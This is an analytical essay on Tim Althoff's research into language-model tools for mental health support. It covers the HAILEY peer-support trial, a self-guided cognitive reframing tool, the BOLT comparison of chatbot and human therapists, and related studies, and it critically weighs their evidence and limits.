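# Tim Althoff on language models in mental health care

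## Althoff's position and the trial of AI advice for peer supporters

Tim Althoff, a computer scientist and associate professor at the University of Washington, builds and tests language models for mental health support. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce or classify text. Althoff has a PhD from Stanford and heads the Behavioral Data Science Group, which Althoff says also works on misinformation, public health and the reproducibility of research. Althoff's interest in mental health goes back to at least 2016, when Althoff, Kevin Clark and Jure Leskovec published a large-scale analysis of counselling conversations.

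Althoff (2023) wrote in the abstract of a Stanford talk that more than a billion people have a mental health condition and most don't get the treatment they need. In slides for a National Academies forum, Althoff (2022) added that there may never be enough professionals to meet the need. Many people who go without treatment turn to sites such as TalkLife, the largest of its kind, where users post about what is troubling them and other users answer. These peer supporters are volunteers, and hardly any have training. Althoff proposes using AI to help the supporters, so that people in distress still talk to a human being.

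The 2022 slides call this "AI-in-the-loop, on a back-seat, with human supervision". Two people hold the conversation, and the AI only makes suggestions, which the human helper may refuse. In the talk *Language models as temporary training wheels to improve mental health*, Althoff argues that help from a model should build people's own skills until they can do without it. With co-authors, he has also argued for limiting harm from the outset, evaluating such tools together with clinicians and users, and developing models that serve people with differing values (pluralistic alignment).

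Althoff says the technology is not meant to replace therapists. In KING 5's television report *UW researchers develop AI tool for therapy*, he said it "actually does not try to do that", and that the therapist in question "most of the time doesn't even exist", because the person never had access to one. But if the alternative is no help at all, an AI that talks to people directly would also be an improvement, provided it did no harm. Keeping a human in the conversation therefore requires a further argument about quality or safety, and the main evidence Althoff has offered for it is the trial of a tool named HAILEY.

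### How HAILEY works

Ashish Sharma, Inna Lin, Adam Miner, David Atkins and Althoff made HAILEY, a writing aid for peer supporters. Miner and Atkins are clinical psychologists, and Atkins co-founded Lyssn.io, a company that makes tools for training and supervising therapists. Sharma, Lin and colleagues first described HAILEY in *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in January 2023.

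The tool aims to raise expressed empathy, meaning the empathy that raters or a classifier find in a written reply, not what the recipient feels. On the team's scale, a reply earns points for reacting with emotion ("I feel sorry for you"), showing an understanding of the other person's experience ("This must be terrifying") and asking about it ("Are you feeling alone right now?"). Each is scored 0, 1 or 2, for a total of 0 to 6. Althoff told UW News in 2023 that annotators had marked up 10,000 TalkLife replies. The team trained a classifier on them that gets the level right about 80% of the time. The average TalkLife reply scores 1.09 by this measure, and supporters do not get better with practice, according to Althoff's slides.

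Suppose someone posts, "My job is becoming more and more stressful with each passing day," and a supporter starts typing, "Don't worry! I'm there for you." A prompt above the text box offers help. If the supporter taps it, HAILEY suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. The supporter can accept either change with one tap, reword the suggestions, load different ones, flag them as inappropriate, or carry on without them. If the draft is already very empathic, HAILEY just gives brief approval.

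(The line about the boss is an odd choice of showcase. It is phrased as a question, but most readers would take it as advice, and one participant in the trial came away resolving to stop jumping to suggestions before being empathic.)

The suggestions come from PARTNER, a rewriting model. Sharma, Lin and colleagues built it on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and describe it in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support* (2021). PARTNER processes the seeker's post and two sentences of the draft reply at a time. It then selects one of six actions: inserting a sentence in one of three positions, replacing one of the two sentences, or stopping. If the action requires a new sentence, PARTNER generates it.

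Teaching it to do this was awkward, because nobody had a large collection of the same replies before and after improvement. The team manufactured one by working backwards. They took replies that already contained a highly empathic sentence, deleted the sentence, and trained the model to turn the stripped version back into the original. After this warm start came reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out edits and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was a weighted sum:

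reward = 1.0 × (gain in empathy) + 10 × (fluency) + 0.1 × (coherence) + 0.1 × (fit to the seeker's post)

The gain in empathy is the classifier's score for the new reply minus its score for the old one. The other terms are meant to stop the model from producing incoherent text or answering every post with the same "I understand how you feel". The terms run on different scales, so their weights are not comparable. The model's edits raised the empathy score by an average of 0.75 after the warm start alone and 1.64 after reinforcement learning. Graduate students in clinical psychology still preferred experts' rewrites to PARTNER's 80 to 90% of the time.

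### The trial

In 2021 the team ran a randomized trial, which assigns participants to conditions by chance so that a difference in outcome comes from the condition. Of the 300 TalkLife users who took part, 161 wrote replies alone and 139 could use HAILEY. Everyone first read a short lesson on empathy and then answered ten real TalkLife posts. Both groups received the same sets of posts. The session took about twenty minutes.

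Replies written with HAILEY averaged 1.77 on the empathy scale, against 1.48 without it. The difference of 0.29 is a 19.6% increase over the unassisted average, the figure given in the paper's abstract, but it is modest relative to the scale, at about a twentieth of the range. Other TalkLife users also compared the replies in pairs. They judged the AI-assisted reply more empathic 46.9% of the time and the unassisted one 37.4%, and the rest were ties. Excluding ties, they chose the assisted reply about 56% of the time.

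In the Stanford abstract, Althoff describes the feedback as "outperforming traditional training methods", but the trial did not test that. Both groups had the training, and no group had HAILEY without it, so the trial shows only that HAILEY adds something to a short lesson. The lesson itself may have helped a good deal. Earlier replies to the same TalkLife posts had averaged 1.11, and the unassisted group scored 0.37 points higher, a bigger gap than the one between the assisted and unassisted groups. Some of that 0.37-point difference is probably due to who volunteers for a study like this, as the paper acknowledges.

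Participants who said that writing replies was challenging gained more from HAILEY than the others did. Among them, the score was 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without, an increase of 39%, compared with 12% among the others. This result is attractive for anyone who wants AI to improve the weakest helpers, but it comes from a post hoc analysis, and participants answered the question about difficulty after they had finished writing, when having had HAILEY (or not) could have affected their answers. Althoff's slides from April 2022 give the same two gains as 70% and 17%, which is another reason not to rely on the exact size. A more reliable comparison uses experience of peer support, which participants reported at the start. Those with no experience gained 34%, and those with experience gained 13%.

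On reliance, Sharma and colleagues sorted 116 of the 139 HAILEY users by how they had worked with it:

| How often they consulted HAILEY | Share of users |
|---|---|
| For every post | 15.5% |
| Often | 56.0% |
| Once | 6.0% |
| Never | 22.4% |

Only 2.6% both consulted the AI every time and used what it gave them, so the team concludes that people did not rely on it excessively. Althoff told UW News that supporters would treat the feedback as "broader inspiration" and did not follow it blindly. Some (18%) did take the idea and put it in their own words, but the most common way of using a suggestion (65%) was to insert it directly with a click. The instructions had also "strongly recommended" checking the suggestions every time, so the 22% who never looked were ignoring advice. Their replies scored lowest, at 1.13, which the team takes as a sign that consulting the AI could have helped them.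 But the group that had no AI to consult scored much higher, at 1.48, so it is more likely that those who never looked were making less of an effort.

About 70% of HAILEY users felt more confident afterwards. Scores fell over the second half of the session in both groups, by 26% without HAILEY and 5% with it, so the tool seems to help people when they tire. It is less clear whether they became more skilled, because the trial did not test whether their replies stayed better without the tool.

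### Safety

The main safeguard is that HAILEY advises the supporter, who is less likely to be in crisis and can reject a bad suggestion before anyone else sees it. The team also used a list of text patterns to screen out posts about suicide and self-harm, and applied the same screen to the AI's suggestions. Participants had a flag button and a crisis line. The trial ran on a separate site that resembled TalkLife, where no replies were sent to the people who had written the posts.

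Participants flagged 1.6% of the 1,390 posts and 2.9% of the 1,939 batches of feedback, mostly because a post was unclear or a suggestion irrelevant. Six cases needed a closer look. In one, someone had put spaces inside a self-harm term in a post, which got it past the screen. In another, the AI's suggestion contained a term related to self-harm. Three involved swearing, at least some of it friendly, and one suggestion was plainly offensive ("It's a bad face"). These numbers are low for a model of that age, but the team had already tried to remove the dangerous cases from the conversations, so they are weak evidence of how HAILEY would do with someone at risk.

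### The empathy score and the AI-only replies

The trial had no clinical outcome and did not measure whether distressed people felt better or even felt understood. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this and defend expressed empathy as a stand-in because psychotherapy research links it to good results. But that research studied therapy, which is very different from a single written reply from a stranger.

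A more specific problem is that the classifier that scored the replies also supplied the reward for training PARTNER, the model behind HAILEY's suggestions. PARTNER was optimised to raise that score, so some increase was almost guaranteed if people accepted its suggestions. The paper says this overlap "likely explains" the high scores of replies the AI wrote alone. The same reasoning must apply, more weakly, to replies in which people inserted the AI's sentences.

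The team gave another 30 participants a different tool, which showed them the classifier's score for their draft but left them to improve it themselves. Their replies scored 2.24, compared with 1.77 for replies written with HAILEY, but human raters preferred the HAILEY replies, 47.8% to 37.9%. People who can see the score can evidently raise it without sounding more empathic to others. The 19.6% figure therefore deserves less weight than the human raters' judgment, which points the same way but is much less dramatic.

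Then there is the claim that matters most for Althoff's position. Althoff told UW News that the collaboration "led to better outcomes than either one on their own". The randomized groups can't support the half of this that concerns AI alone, because no group consisted of AI alone. The paper's supplement has a separate comparison, in which PARTNER wrote the replies and TalkLife users rated them:

| | People alone | People with HAILEY | AI alone |
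|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy score (0 to 6) | 1.48 | 1.77 | 2.10 |
| Preferred as more empathic | 37.4% | 46.9% | 48.2% |
| Judged to be human-written | 69.6% | 65.4% | 36.5% |

Human raters saw no reliable difference in empathy between the collaboration and the AI alone. The classifier favoured the AI, though that may not count for much here. The collaboration did better on authenticity, which in this study means whether a rater thought a human had written the reply. The paper fairly states that only the combination was both highly empathic and highly authentic, but in the interview Althoff leaves out the condition that makes this claim true.

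### Replies by newer models

A GPT-2 descendant had already matched the assisted humans on empathy, so one would expect later models to do better than unassisted humans, and they do. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared replies by GPT-4 with replies by trained volunteers from a Toronto crisis line. Raters gave the AI 4.08 out of 5 for compassion and the volunteers 3.47. There were only five volunteers, and they usually work by telephone, so the study doesn't show AI outdoing experts as clearly as its title suggests. The raters were also judging replies to other people's stories rather than their own.

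Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) came closer to measuring the recipient's experience in *Empathy on Demand*. They asked 431 people to read a scenario of verbal harassment and then a reply to it. Participants felt more heard and more able to cope after replies by GPT-4o than after replies by laypeople or mental health professionals. When GPT-4o rated the replies for perspective-taking, it scored those by language models about four standard deviations above the professionals'. People who rated a sample of the replies also favored the language models, but by only about half a standard deviation.

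*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) comes closest to real use. In one of its four studies, 148 people described situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond, knowing that real replies would follow. They chose the human 58% of the time (57 to 62% across all four studies). Yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathic and felt more heard by them, even though they knew which replies came from the AI. The AI's lead was small, about a quarter of a point. It was also small in the study that used human replies picked for their quality, and there the AI had no consistent advantage on authenticity or on feeling connected to the responder. People rated only replies from a source they had chosen, so the ratings do not come from a clean random comparison.

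Knowing that an AI wrote a reply usually matters somewhat to recipients. In the experiments by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the AI's lead over the crisis volunteers fell by more than half, from 0.83 to 0.38, when labels showed who had written each reply. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) is an exception, since people preferred AI-written relationship advice regardless of the label. But 31% of its participants failed a recall check, so many may never have registered the label.

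The finding that bears most directly on HAILEY comes from Rubin and others (2025), as reported by Wenger and colleagues. Rubin's team showed people AI-written replies, labelled some of them as human, and asked how strongly readers suspected that an AI had edited the ones labelled human. The stronger the suspicion, the less empathic the reply seemed. A reply written with HAILEY is a human message with AI edits. The raters in the 2021 trial saw no labels, so its good ratings for authenticity apply to readers who don't know that an AI helped. *With HAILEY, researchers demonstrate how AI can lend a helping hand*, a news item from Althoff's department, the Allen School, reports that the team wanted to settle several questions before any real deployment, including what to tell recipients. If honesty requires telling them, the collaboration could lose part of the one advantage it had over the AI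 alone.

The argument that a human author makes for a better reply is therefore weaker now, at least for a single written message to a stranger. Other reasons for keeping a human author have held up better. Most people still choose a human when they have the choice. In the trial, a human supporter stopped the suggestion that contained a self-harm term, and none of the later experiments tests what happens when a bad reply goes straight to the person who asked for help. A supporter can also still be there next week, and ratings of a single message don't measure the value of that connection. By Althoff's figures, TalkLife users were 79% more likely to start following a supporter after an empathic exchange than after an unempathic one.

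## A self-help tool that people use without a therapist

HAILEY's suggestions went to a peer supporter, who could reject them before anyone in distress saw them. *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2024) describes the group's next large project, a tool that gives its suggestions directly to the person who is struggling. The researchers told participants that no human would supervise what the model wrote.

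The tool runs on the website of Mental Health America, a US non-profit whose staff co-wrote the paper. It takes people through cognitive restructuring, a technique from cognitive behavioural therapy for noticing a distorted negative thought and writing a more balanced one. The tool is a self-guided intervention, a mental health exercise done without a therapist.

Althoff defends such tools as "training wheels". In the abstract of his November 2024 talk on this argument, he wrote that models should serve as "initial aids rather than long-term crutches", giving people structure, practice and feedback while they learn skills such as reframing a thought or resolving a conflict.

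It is not obvious how a tool with a single user fits with AI-in-the-loop, which needs two people in the conversation. Althoff still calls the design human-AI collaboration, which is partly fair because the user can edit or ignore the model's suggestions. But someone having a distorted thought is less able than a peer supporter to spot a bad suggestion. The training-wheels argument therefore depends on the tool teaching people the skill, so that they use an unsupervised model only for a while. If they don't learn it, the tool may still comfort them, but the case for it then rests on Althoff's other argument, that many of them would otherwise get no help.

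### How the tool works

Therapists have long used worksheets for cognitive restructuring. Many are now online, but people find them hard to complete alone. The 2024 paper illustrates the tool with a PhD student. The student types a thought, "I'll never complete my PhD," and then the situation behind it, "My research project failed." The student then names an emotion, stressed, and rates its strength at 9 out of 10.

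The model then ranks 13 thinking traps, which are common distorted patterns of thought, by how well they seem to fit. For the student, it puts catastrophizing (assuming the worst) at 70%, fortune telling at 23% and overgeneralizing at 7%. The tool defines each trap and gives an example, and the student picks whichever apply. The percentages are less exact than they look, since the model's first choice was right only 63% of the time in testing.

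In the last step, the student replaces the negative thought with a more balanced one, called a reframe. The model suggests three to start from. One begins "I'm imagining the worst-case scenario" and treats the failed project as experience for later ones. The student can edit a suggestion or write a reframe from scratch, with tips on countering the chosen trap. A menu offers further suggestions that are closer to the student's situation, propose next steps, or give more support and validation.

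The suggestions come from GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT, guided by examples from clinicians. Sharma, Rushton and colleagues (2023) developed this part in *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction*. They gathered 300 pairs of situations and thoughts, 120 of them from visitors to Mental Health America's website. Fifteen practitioners and clinical psychology graduate students wrote 600 reframes, two for each pair, and marked which was stronger on qualities such as empathy and specificity.

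When someone enters a new situation and thought, the system finds the five most similar cases in this collection and gives them to GPT-3 as examples to follow. It ranks the stored cases by

similarity = cos(stored situation, new situation) × cos(stored thought, new thought)

where cos is the cosine similarity of two texts once a model has turned them into lists of numbers. It is close to 1 when the texts are very alike, and multiplying the two values favours cases that match on both counts. The team had first tried a fixed set of examples, but GPT-3 often went wrong on problems unlike any in the set, such as an anxious person's "racing thoughts".

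Three practitioners rated the resulting reframes 4.11 out of 5 for helpfulness. GPT-3 scored 3.98 when given five expert examples chosen at random, so the matching raised the score only slightly. An older model built to put a positive slant on negative text scored 2.40.

### Which reframes people prefer

The team also used the clinicians' comparisons to vary one quality of a reframe at a time. To make a reframe more empathic, for example, they showed GPT-3 five pairs in which the second version was more empathic. They then ran a month-long field study with 2,067 visitors to the Mental Health America site. Some of these visitors chose between versions that were low, medium or high on one quality.

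| Quality varied | Chose the high version | Chose the low version |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 39.7% | 25.5% |
| Specificity | 39.2% | 27.4% |
| Positivity | 29.6% | 38.3% |

The result for positivity is the most useful one for a designer, because models easily produce cheerful text. For someone who has just lost a programming contest, the paper's example of an overly positive reframe is "I'm going to win every hackathon from now on". The team suggests that people who already feel bad find such thoughts hard to adopt.

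Other participants each rated a single reframe. Those who saw a highly specific one found it more helpful than those who saw a vague one (3.42 against 3.12 out of 5). Reframes that suggested something to do were also rated more helpful and more memorable. This evidence is weaker because the team did not randomly assign these qualities. Some problems are easier to act on than others, and people with those problems may give higher ratings whatever they read.

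A model's attempt to be specific can also fail when it knows too little. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of another AI reframing tool, one man was given the suggestion "I can find ways to stay connected and supported". He called it "empty talk" because the cause of his trouble was outside his control. Another participant said an AI-written reframe had given her some reassurance and made her less hard on herself.

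### The 2024 field study

Of the 43,347 people who agreed to take part in the larger study, 15,531 (36%) completed the outcome survey. Sharma and colleagues note that online self-guided tools commonly lose between 70% and 99.5% of their users, so this is a good rate. But the results leave out everyone who quit before completing the survey, and people the tool wasn't helping had more reason to quit.

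The main analysis covers 1,922 people, who rated the strength of their negative emotion from 1 to 10 before and after using the tool. The emotion was weaker afterwards for 67.6% of them, unchanged for 24.6% and stronger for 7.8%, mostly by one point. The average fall was 1.9 points. About 66% said the reframe helped them with the thought they were struggling with.

These are before-and-after figures with no comparison group, so they don't show how much of the change the tool caused. People tend to visit such a site when they feel particularly bad, and many would have felt somewhat better soon anyway. The same problem affects the finding that people who started above 7 improved more than the rest (2.13 points against 0.95). The team takes this as a sign that the tool may help these people more, but high scores have further to fall and tend to move back towards the average when measured again.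 These people also rated their reframes as less helpful than the others did, and said they had learned less.

The randomized trials within the study are more reliable, though they answer narrower questions. Each one tested a single feature of the tool:

| Feature | Participants | With the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option to request further suggestions | 2,165 | Emotion fell by 2.19 points | Emotion fell by 1.77 points |
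| Describing the situation | 1,636 | Helpfulness 3.31 out of 5 | 3.22 |
| Naming the emotion | 4,016 | Relatability 3.72 out of 5 | 3.87 |
| Teaching material on thinking traps | 1,850 | No significant difference in any outcome | |

The option to request more suggestions had the clearest benefit, an effect on emotion (p = 0.019), even though only 39% of the people who had the option used it. It made no significant difference to the other four outcomes, including learning, and the effect on emotion would not be significant after a standard correction for testing five outcomes. Asking people about their emotions seems to have backfired because the model didn't use their answers. The team thinks people expected the suggestions to take those answers into account.

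None of these trials compared the tool with the same exercise without a language model. The team's first design hypothesis was that the model's help makes the exercise work better, and they assessed it only through participants' written comments. In the abstract of the 2023 talk for the Stanford NLP Group, Althoff claimed "far superior engagement and completion rates" over a version without AI, but the experiments in the 2024 paper do not include that comparison.

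A Japanese trial by So, Sekizawa and colleagues (2026), *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*, comes closer to it. They assigned 1,187 adults to a six-week course of cognitive restructuring with automated feedback, the same course without feedback, or a waiting list. The feedback came from an older kind of language-processing system that drew on 28,718 earlier records. People who got feedback were more likely to do the exercise each week (odds ratio 1.23), which supports a milder version of Althoff's claim. Average depression scores did not differ significantly between the three groups at the end of the course or three months later. Since the course without AI did not beat the waiting list on this measure, the trial provides little evidence on whether better AI feedback could reduce depression.

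### Safety

The Mental Health America tool filtered its suggestions with a commercial system that blocks hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, and with a list of 50 text patterns, similar to HAILEY's. Participants again had access to a crisis line and a flag button.

They flagged 301 of 46,593 suggestions, or 0.65%, and none of these mentioned suicide or self-harm. In a few dozen cases, the model had repeated the user's self-criticism. For example, it suggested "I may be a 'failure', but I'm still trying my best" to someone who had written "I'm a failure". This fault is hard to filter out because repeating part of what someone said often makes a reply feel personal and understanding.

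The flagging rate is more reassuring about crude failures than subtle ones. Someone who already believes they are a failure may not flag a sentence that agrees. A filter that checks only the model's words also can't detect when a harmless-looking reframe is the wrong response to what the person wrote.

### Whether people learn the skill

About 67% of participants agreed that they had "learned how I can deal with future negative thoughts". They answered immediately after using the tool once, so this measures confidence more than skill. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that testing the skill would require asking people later whether they had caught a negative thought in daily life and reframed it themselves. The Competencies of Cognitive Therapy Scale is a standard questionnaire for this, but the researchers considered a longer study outside the scope of their work.

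Their trials give some reason to doubt that people learn to restructure thoughts on their own. The material meant to teach about thinking traps did not increase even self-reported learning. The feature that most improved people's emotions gave them more help from the model, whereas a tool meant to teach independence would gradually give less. The paper warns that a tool which takes away the "productive struggle" of restructuring a thought probably won't teach much.

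The group's best evidence of learning comes from another tool, IMBUE. In *IMBUE* (Lin, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), people rehearsed a difficult conversation, such as asking a boss for a raise, with a GPT-4 chatbot that played the other person and was hard to persuade. The tool teaches skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, including describing the facts without judgement, saying how one feels and asserting what one wants. It suggests a skill before each message. The learner chooses a skill and writes the message before the model rates it and proposes improvements, using examples from six clinicians. This order is an important difference from the restructuring tool, which offers finished reframes before the user has tried to write one.

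In a randomized trial with 86 people, skill ratings rose by 17.6% after one session for those who got feedback and by 0.1% for those who only rehearsed. Lin and colleagues then gave everyone a new and harder situation without feedback. The feedback group's ratings were still higher than before training, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). The gains in confidence and the reduction in fear did not carry over to the new situation.

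This tested learners' skill without the model's advice, which the restructuring study did not do. But the test came right after the training, and the model that had given the feedback also rated the messages, much as HAILEY's classifier scored replies it had helped to shape. Learners may have picked up what this model rates highly. Lin and colleagues say the long-term effect has yet to be studied.

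Newer work on reframing has focused on other questions. In *AI-Facilitated Cognitive Reappraisal via Socrates 2.0* (2025), Held, Pridgen and colleagues let 61 adults use a similar tool for four weeks and measured their symptoms after a month. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues studied short-term changes in stress around a single session.

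Outside mental health, researchers have tested how people perform once AI help is removed, and the results are mostly discouraging. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) cites an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48%. When the tutor was removed, these students did 17% worse in the exam than students who had never had it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI on a reading task later solved 76% of the problems without it, compared with 89% for a control group, and they skipped more problems. According to the review, a drop right after the help ends may partly reflect lost motivation. Reframing one's own thoughts also differs from taking an exam, and a reframe suggested by a tool may do some good even if the person could not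 have written it. Still, given these results, it isn't safe to assume that people who do well with a tool are learning to manage without it.

### Dependence

People can also come to depend on an AI emotionally. Aghakhani and Rezapour (2026), of Drexel University, studied this in *Like a Therapist, But Not*, a paper for the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They used language models to label 5,126 Reddit posts about using AI such as ChatGPT for emotional support. The labels covered three things that therapists look for in their relationship with a client: useful tasks, shared goals and an emotional bond.

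Posters' feelings about the AI were strongly associated with whether it helped with tasks (0.93 on a scale where 1 is a perfect association) and goals (0.79), and barely associated with the strength of the bond (0.12). The 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because a person who writes that an AI helped them cope will nearly always sound positive about it. The pattern of complaints is more informative. About half of the posts mentioned a risk or limitation. Dependence was the most common, especially among people who used AI for companionship. Posts that described a strong bond but were negative about the AI often reported addiction or emotional dependence.

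Drexel University's *Drexel Study Reveals How People Use AI for Mental Health Support* adds that, for nearly all uses, more people saw AI as complementing therapy than as better or worse. The paper's overall counts are less favourable, with 639 posts calling AI worse, 478 complementary and 163 better. All of this evidence comes from people who chose to post, so it can't establish how common dependence is or what causes it. The same limit applies to a second Drexel study, which examined more than 300 posts by teenagers about relying too much on the companion app Character.AI. According to Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots*, many had started using it for emotional support or entertainment.

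On this evidence, the Mental Health America tool is on the safer side because it has a set task, an end point and no character to befriend. Some users asked for something more like ChatGPT, but the team kept the worksheet format because an open-ended chat is harder to keep to a therapeutic procedure. The format should limit emotional attachment, but it would not stop someone from coming back for a ready-made reframe whenever they have a bad thought.

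To prevent that, the tool would have to offer less help as a person improves. Participants in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of young adults in the US, wanted AI support to work this way, and one of them used Althoff's image, saying "you take the training wheels off". At the time of the 2023 paper, the Mental Health America tool could not do this because the team did not link one visit to the next, in order to protect privacy. The tool therefore treated a person on their tenth visit as a beginner. The 2024 paper leaves adjusting the difficulty to the user's skill for future research.

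## How to judge AI that counsels people directly

The Mental Health America tool keeps its users to one exercise. With a chatbot that acts as a therapist, people can raise anything and the model can answer in any way, so checking individual suggestions is no longer enough. Althoff's group took up this problem in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which presents BOLT, a method for comparing a language model's behaviour with that of good and bad human therapists. Althoff and his three co-authors state prominently that they are not advocating using language models in therapy.

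### Comparing models with human therapists

BOLT sorts what a therapist does into 13 behaviours. Six are reflections, in which the therapist restates something the client has expressed, such as a need or an emotion. Three are open questions, and two involve solutions (solving a problem and making a plan). The other two are normalizing (reassuring clients that their feelings are understandable) and psychoeducation (explaining symptoms or treatment). Six more labels cover what the client does, such as sharing a negative emotion or gaining an insight. A GPT model assigns all the labels, guided by definitions and examples.

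The standard of quality comes from 259 transcripts of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out the client's own reasons for changing. Earlier researchers had judged 155 of the sessions high-quality and 104 low-quality. Therapists in the better sessions asked more about the client's experiences, reflected emotions more and offered solutions less.

Chiu and colleagues did not want to expose distressed people to an untested chatbot, so they simulated the conversations in two ways. In one, the model received a real transcript up to a client's turn and wrote the next reply. In the other, GPT-4 received a real transcript and played the same client meeting a different therapist "in a parallel universe", for up to 20 turns.

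Suppose a client says that work and family have become too much. "You are feeling overwhelmed" would be a reflection, while proposing a weekly schedule would be problem-solving. BOLT labels the client's turn as sharing a negative emotion, labels the reply, and calculates how often each kind of reply follows such a turn. Good therapists reflected the emotion 15.9 percentage points more often than poor ones. GPT-4 offered solutions 18.1 points more often than the average human therapist, GPT-3.5 16.6 points and the larger Llama 2 model 14.2 points. Poor therapists also tend to offer solutions at this moment, so BOLT counts the habit as undesirable. (HAILEY's "Have you tried talking to your boss?" is an example of the same habit.)

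The team suspects the habit comes from training, in which people reward a model for immediately helpful replies. Telling GPT-4 to offer fewer solutions cut its problem-solving from 47.6% of replies to 26.5%, still above the human average. Few people who open ChatGPT in distress would know to give it that instruction.

According to the abstract, the models "often resemble" low-quality therapy. The paper's own totals, which average results on how often, when and in response to what each behaviour occurred, are more mixed:

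| Model | Closer to high-quality therapy | Closer to low-quality therapy | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.7% | 32.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.7% | 37.6% | 33.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 38.4% | 24.8% | 36.7% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 28.2% | 24.8% | 47.0% |

Only GPT-3.5 had more bad results than good ones. The abstract's conclusion is a better description of the models' strong tendency to try to solve problems than of the comparison as a whole.

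These scores are out of date, since all four models are several generations old. The method itself measures what a therapist does and when, but not how skilfully or whether clients get better. Its labels are rough, with an accuracy score (macro-F1) of 57.7% on the therapist behaviours, against 14.1% for random guessing. Motivational interviewing also discourages advice more than most therapies do, so a good therapist of another school might do badly on this test, although the team found similar patterns in 212 transcripts of more varied therapy.

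A later study suggests that AI can now do much better. Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* summarizes an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine*, in which 227 people had live sessions with a licensed therapist, a standard language model, or the same model with Limbic's software added. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. The company says that AI reached and exceeded "the highest levels of therapeutic performance". But this study also judged the quality of sessions, not whether people recovered.

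### What a full evaluation would cover

Althoff and 15 co-authors set out a broader standard in 2026. Arnaout, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health*, divide tools into three kinds. Assessment tools estimate someone's psychological state, for example by screening for depression. Interventions, such as therapy chatbots, try to change it. Information synthesis tools help practitioners or researchers, for example by summarizing sessions. Each kind should face the same four tests, but what a test asks depends on the tool. For a chatbot that counsels people, they come to roughly this:

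| Test | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Validity | Whether it causes the intended improvement, without harmful side effects |
| Reliability | Whether the effect holds over time and for different groups of people |
| Implementation | Whether it works in ordinary use, and whether people accept it and use it as intended |
| Maintenance | Whether the benefit lasts, and whether new risks appear, such as people avoiding human care |

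Arnaout and colleagues do not expect every prototype to pass all four. At the early stage of maturity, researchers check technical performance, usually on existing data. At the intermediate stage, they add expert judgement and studies with users. The advanced stage covers deployment, including long-term effects, equity and monitoring for failures. The team placed 68% of a random sample of 60 papers at the early stage, 32% at the intermediate stage and none at the advanced stage.

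The sample came from a survey of 135 papers on mental health, published over five years at computational linguistics venues. About half had no human evaluation (the paper gives both 52% and 54%) and relied only on automatic metrics, such as how closely a model's output matches a reference text. Another figure, 29%, is for papers that had human evaluation without experts. It is unclear whether this is a share of all the papers or only of those with human evaluation, so the proportion that involved a domain expert could be about a fifth or about a third. Many of the papers concern tasks such as detecting depression in social media posts, so the figures describe a research field more than they describe therapy chatbots. BOLT would itself count as having no human evaluation, and defends this choice as a way to avoid harm and keep costs down.

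The 2026 paper applies its tests to five projects, including the cognitive restructuring tool by Althoff's group. It credits the tool with validity, reliability, safety, equity and maintenance, and reports that it has served over 160,000 people. The paper lists things that remain untested for each of the other four projects, but none for Althoff's. Yet by the paper's own standard, an intervention should ideally have "prospective or randomized evaluations" of its benefit, and the tool's randomized trials tested only individual features.

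### How far experts agree

Arnaout and colleagues want more experts involved, but that would help less if experts disagree about what makes a good reply. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists independently scored each reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy and the severity of possible harm.

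The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and close to 0 when their scores barely distinguish better replies from worse ones. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. Agreement on the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The three psychiatrists' averaged scores were more stable, but their correlations were still only 0.223 to 0.556.

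The psychiatrists agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply acknowledged the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 on this factor because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both had understood the instructions, and it isn't clear that more training would have made them agree. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging a 2 and a 4 in such a case produces a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

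They also report that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm, where it matters most. This finding is less solid, because their table shows slightly more disagreement about hallucinations, and the gap between suicide and ADHD, the topic with the least disagreement, is only 0.14 points on the five-point scale. The harm scores are also confusing, since 5 is the best score on every factor in the methods section, but a high harm score is bad in the results. If 5 was the best, the strictest psychiatrist thought most of the replies were nearly harmless and objected mainly to their disclaimers and manner.

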